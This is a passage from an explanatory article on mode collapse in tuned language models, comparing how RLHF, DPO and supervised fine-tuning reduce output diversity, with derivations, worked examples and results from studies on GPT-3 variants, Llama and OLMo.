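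After the researcher had written the post, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had made the model less well calibrated, with lower-entropy answers on test questions. The researcher added this as a counterexample and concluded only that mode collapse was less clear-cut than many on LessWrong believed, and that there was no strong argument that RLHF should cause more of it than fine-tuning.

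### Rhyming verse

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with GPT-3's poetry since 2020, was not convinced. In his experience, davinci's output varied most, text-davinci-002's less and text-davinci-003's least. He spent a few hours generating Japanese waka verse but got no usable poems from text-davinci-003, whose attempts he called "hopelessly Hallmarkesque". text-davinci-002 also had a bland default, but he could steer it away from that with a better prompt or a few examples, and it easily changed topic and even form.

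His main example was rhyme. ChatGPT impressed people at its release with long stretches of correctly rhymed verse. After reading more of its poetry, Gwern concluded that ChatGPT could write only one kind of poem, with rhymed four-line stanzas, very regular lines and often an uplifting ending. Explicit instructions and examples rarely got it to write anything else.

Scale AI had counted rhyme as an improvement in text-davinci-003. This change can look like a new ability when someone asks for one rhyming poem, but like mode collapse when they ask for many poems of different kinds.

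Gwern suspected that human ratings were responsible. Anyone can tell whether a poem rhymes, while judging free verse takes more skill, so raters would tend to prefer rhyme. Tokens largely hide how words sound, so neither the reward model nor the tuned model could learn rhyme in general. The tuned model would do best by memorizing reliable rhymes and avoiding everything else. Standard RLHF also scores each answer separately, with no bonus for variety, so a model can tell its best joke every time without lowering its score.

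Other researchers also found narrow output. Sawicki and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who rarely rhymed, and asked for more in his style. About three-quarters of the results were still in rhymed, regular stanzas. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for jokes and found that more than 90% of 1,008 answers were the same 25 jokes. Neither study included text-davinci-002 or code-davinci-002, so they show that later models' output was narrow, but not that PPO caused it.

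Anthropic's Claude 2 and 3 models are a partial counterexample. In a later overview, *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern judged their style less objectionable than ChatGPT's, although Anthropic had also trained them with reinforcement learning, using feedback from an AI. If he is right, the source of the feedback matters as well as the algorithm. But this is one reader's taste, and the companies' models differ in many other ways.

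### Three kinds of variety

Gwern also objected to how the March post measured variety. In the anecdote about the over-optimized model whose stories all ended at a wedding party, the next token might have been as uncertain as in any other story, so only comparing whole stories would reveal the problem. He suggested comparing texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researcher had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model but gave up because it put similar completions far apart.

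Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens at one point in a text. Variety per prompt measures how much the model's answers to the same prompt differ. Variety across prompts measures how much its answers to different prompts differ, and it is low if the model writes every poem as a rhymed quatrain, whatever the topic.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it chooses freely among ten synonyms at each of five points in a sentence, it has 16.6 bits of entropy and can write 100,000 different sentences, but they all mean nearly the same thing. Another model might choose among 16 completely different stories with its first token and have no choice over the next 99. Its stories would vary much more, even though it would average only 0.04 bits per token.

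In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models under controlled conditions and measured both the spread of next-token predictions (token entropy) and the variety of complete outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and the reward-based step affected these two kinds of diversity differently. Researchers who measure only token entropy can therefore attribute mode collapse to a different stage than those who compare complete outputs.

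Other tests of OpenAI's series were less favorable to the tuned models than the March test. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared several models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with the public's answers. text-davinci-003's answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, although the public was divided. On this question, the PPO model's probabilities were extremely concentrated even for a single token. Requests for random integers are very different from political questions, and a model's tuning data probably contains more text like the political questions.

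Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with davinci, or with a tuned InstructGPT model. The tuned model made different people's essays more alike, but davinci did not. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) lists this experiment among the evidence for mode collapse. The experiment shows that the loss of variety can carry over into what people write with a model's help. But because the baseline was davinci, it cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of new pretraining.

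### How a reward narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning and supervised tuning can both make a model's answers less varied, for different reasons. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the RLHF Book's course, describes the same kind of KL-penalized objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. With p(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the trained model's and r(y) for the reward, it is

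J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y))].

To see why the optimum has the exponential form already given for InstructGPT, define a new distribution

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible π is q.

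In the four-answer example from the account of FeedME, suppose answer A gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The reward model then predicts that labelers would prefer A to any one of the others 73% of the time.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
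| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.85 | | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The moderate preference for A has become near certainty. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because the reference model already gave A a probability of 40%. Moving all the probability to A adds a penalty of β · log(1 / 0.4), which is 0.18 at β = 0.2, and raises the average reward by 0.6. This is a problem for the March 2023 argument that the penalty protects entropy, because the penalty is large only for large moves away from the reference model, and collapsing onto an answer that is already common is a small one.

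Reinforcement learning does not have to reduce entropy, though. If all four answers earned the same reward, the optimum would be the reference distribution. If only D earned the reward, D would rise to 45% at β = 0.5, and the entropy would be 1.83 bits, almost unchanged. At β = 0.2, D would reach 94%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2026 result by GX-Chen and colleagues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a single-peaked target by construction. In this example, the single peak appears when β is small compared with the differences in reward.

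Supervised tuning does not inherently push a model toward a single answer. It makes outputs less varied only if the training data are narrow, as they can be with FeedME. Experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* support this. Outputs were less varied than the target data for some combinations of model and dataset and more varied for others, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases.

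The supervised loss is also very large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer in the training data. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model can stop giving a good answer and still earn the full reward from another.

### Raters' preference for typical answers

The calculation above assumes that labelers consider A better. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced "Verbalized Sampling", gave a reason why labelers might favor common answers that are no better than the rest. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes their finding, labelers tend to choose the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned the labelers' preferences perfectly would learn this "typicality bias" too, so collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

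A small bias is enough. Suppose the four answers are equally good, but the reward contains an extra term, α log p(y), for being typical. The optimum is then proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β).

With α = 0.2, annotators would choose A over B 51% of the time and over D, the rarest answer, 57% of the time. At the InstructGPT paper's β of 0.02, the exponent is 11, and A's probability would rise from 40% to 96%. Even if training stopped well short of this optimum, a preference barely noticeable in individual ratings could make a model repetitive.

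Typicality bias cannot explain everything janus found. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the bias could strengthen a base model's slight preference for 42 but could not replace it with 97. The bias could also affect models trained without reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's labelers shared it, they would have given typical answers a score of 7 more often, and FeedME would have passed that preference on to text-davinci-002.

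Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and a program then draws one of the jokes. A model asked for one joke can give the most typical one every time, but a list of five has to contain some variety.

Verbalized Sampling may not owe its benefit to stating probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with asking for all the answers at once, on questions with many correct answers. With up to 20 answers from GPT-4o, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 56% of the possible answers, compared with 55% for a plain request in the same format. Another plain request covered 67%, and adding probabilities to it lowered the figure to 62%. Still, both methods got GPT-4o to produce many different answers. A tuned model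 can therefore still be capable of variety that a user who asks for one answer at a time doesn't see, as janus had found with the Python prompt.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised tuning

The most direct comparison of the two methods is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and five colleagues. It compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n sampling and RLHF on summarizing texts and following instructions. The study covered two base models, and the versions it compared shared a base model, unlike davinci and OpenAI's later models.

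Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It uses the same reward as RLHF but does not change the model's weights. It can also narrow the output. In the four-answer example, the best of four samples would be answer A 87% of the time.

Kirk and Mediratta found that RLHF models were less diverse than supervised ones, both in their outputs for a single prompt and across prompts. They measured the range of word sequences, differences in meaning based on sentence embeddings, and whether outputs contradicted each other. However, the RLHF models generalized better to inputs unlike their training data.

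This is good evidence that reinforcement learning against a reward model can narrow outputs beyond what supervised tuning does. The result is closer to Gwern's impression of text-davinci-003 than to the March 2023 measurements, perhaps because Kirk and Mediratta compared complete outputs, as Gwern had recommended. It does not show that every supervised model is more varied than every RLHF model. RLHF started from a supervised model here, so the comparison does not measure how much variety supervised tuning had already removed from the base model.

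### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters against four tuned versions. Three of these were successive stages of Tulu 3, an open training recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The fourth version was Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

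In a test much like janus's, each model gave 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly even, with a slight preference for 7. All the tuned models favored 7 much more strongly, and their distance from an even distribution was typically at least about ten times the base model's. Among the tuned models, the supervised Tulu model was the most even, and Llama-Instruct, which chose 7 most of the time, was the least. Tuning exaggerated a preference the base model already had, whereas in text-davinci-002 it introduced a new one.

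When asked for ten numbers in a row, the models used the integers more evenly, but the tuned models, Llama-Instruct and the Tulu models, avoided repeats. Their most common result was ten different numbers, which uniform random draws would produce about once in 650 attempts. The tuned models therefore varied too little between separate answers and too much within a single answer.

West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered the model's most likely move, so a predictable model lost. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Perfectly random play would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek.

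| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after supervised tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The stage that caused the largest drop depended on the game. In hide and seek, supervised tuning lowered the score by 52 points at the smaller size and 45 at the larger, more than any later stage. In rock paper scissors, supervised tuning lowered it by only 4 and 6 points, while DPO lowered it by about 10 and 13. The models and training data were the same in both games, so the stage that causes mode collapse may depend on the task, even for a single model.

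The poetry test was smaller but is relevant to Gwern's explanation. People compared four-line poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and never the most pleasant. Across the poems, overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Labelers with similar tastes would reward pleasant poems over original ones, whichever method a developer used to train on their ratings. These correlations are rough estimates because the test had only four topics, with 15 poems per topic.

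### Measurements after each stage of training

By 2026, researchers had blamed different training stages for mode collapse. Karouzos and colleagues note that one study blamed DPO in storytelling, O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward step in creative tasks, and another group blamed supervised tuning in reasoning. Two studies from 2026 used the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases a copy of the model after each stage.

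Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured how varied the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2's responses to the same prompt are. They drew ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and gave them to a separate base model. If the responses are alike, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. The score is how hard the tenth is to predict given the other nine, in bits per byte, multiplied by a measure of coherence so that random text does not count as varied.

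| Stage of OLMo 2 | 150 AlpacaEval prompts | 39 NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised tuning accounts for about three quarters of the total fall on the first set of prompts and over 60% on the second. Khoriaty and colleagues call the further drop after DPO significant on both sets, but their results table lists a p-value of 1.0 for AlpacaEval. That p-value is probably a mistake, since a drop as large and consistent as the one they report there is very unlikely to be due to chance.

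Part of the drop in diversity at the supervised stage may come from the prompt format. The base model received the bare prompt, while the tuned models received it in their chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that such templates reduce diversity. The base model may also produce off-topic text, which raises its diversity score without making it more useful.

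Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the training data matter as well as the method. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, also with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The versions belong to three lines with the same base model:

- Think learned in its supervised stage from about 2.3 million answers with written reasoning, produced by two other models.
- Instruct started from the supervised Think model and trained on about 2.2 million further examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
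- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The next table gives the change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over all tasks. Semantic variety is how far apart the answers are in meaning, measured with embeddings.

| Line | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
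| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three methods and ended with about the same variety, but lost it at different points. Think lost so much during supervised tuning on the output of two models that DPO had little left to remove. Instruct regained some variety during supervised tuning on broader data, and DPO then removed much of it. DPO's effect therefore depended heavily on how much variety the supervised stage had left. The comparison by Karouzos and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the data, because the two lines also began supervised tuning from different models and used different preference pairs.

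RL-Zero's 93% does not show that RLHF is harmless, because the RL-Zero models mostly trained for checkable goals. The reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines also rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as the right solution to a mathematical problem, and it has no KL penalty. This is quite different from PPO against a model of human preferences. DPO is the stage closest to RLHF here, since it learns from preferences. RL-Zero's variety also came with lower quality. Its versions answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

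The results also support Gwern's doubts about measuring variety through individual tokens. On a story-writing task, the variety of Think's word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model told more similar stories in more varied wording, so measuring only the wording would have suggested that tuning made the stories more diverse.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Variety can be useful even on tasks with right answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all alike.

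Supervised tuning removed the most variety in OLMo 2 and in the Think line, but reinforcement learning may still be an indirect cause, because the models that supply supervised data may have been trained with it. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teacher models, was trained this way. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern argues that ChatGPT's mode collapse has spread through such data, because developers train other models on its output and those models reproduce the collapse without any RLHF of their own.

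text-davinci-002 is an early case of the same problem, since its highly rated samples also came from earlier models. Its training therefore resembled Think's supervised stage more than it resembled training on answers by many human writers. The Think results make it plausible that imitation alone narrowed text-davinci-002 as much as janus observed, but they cannot show whether PPO had narrowed the models it imitated.
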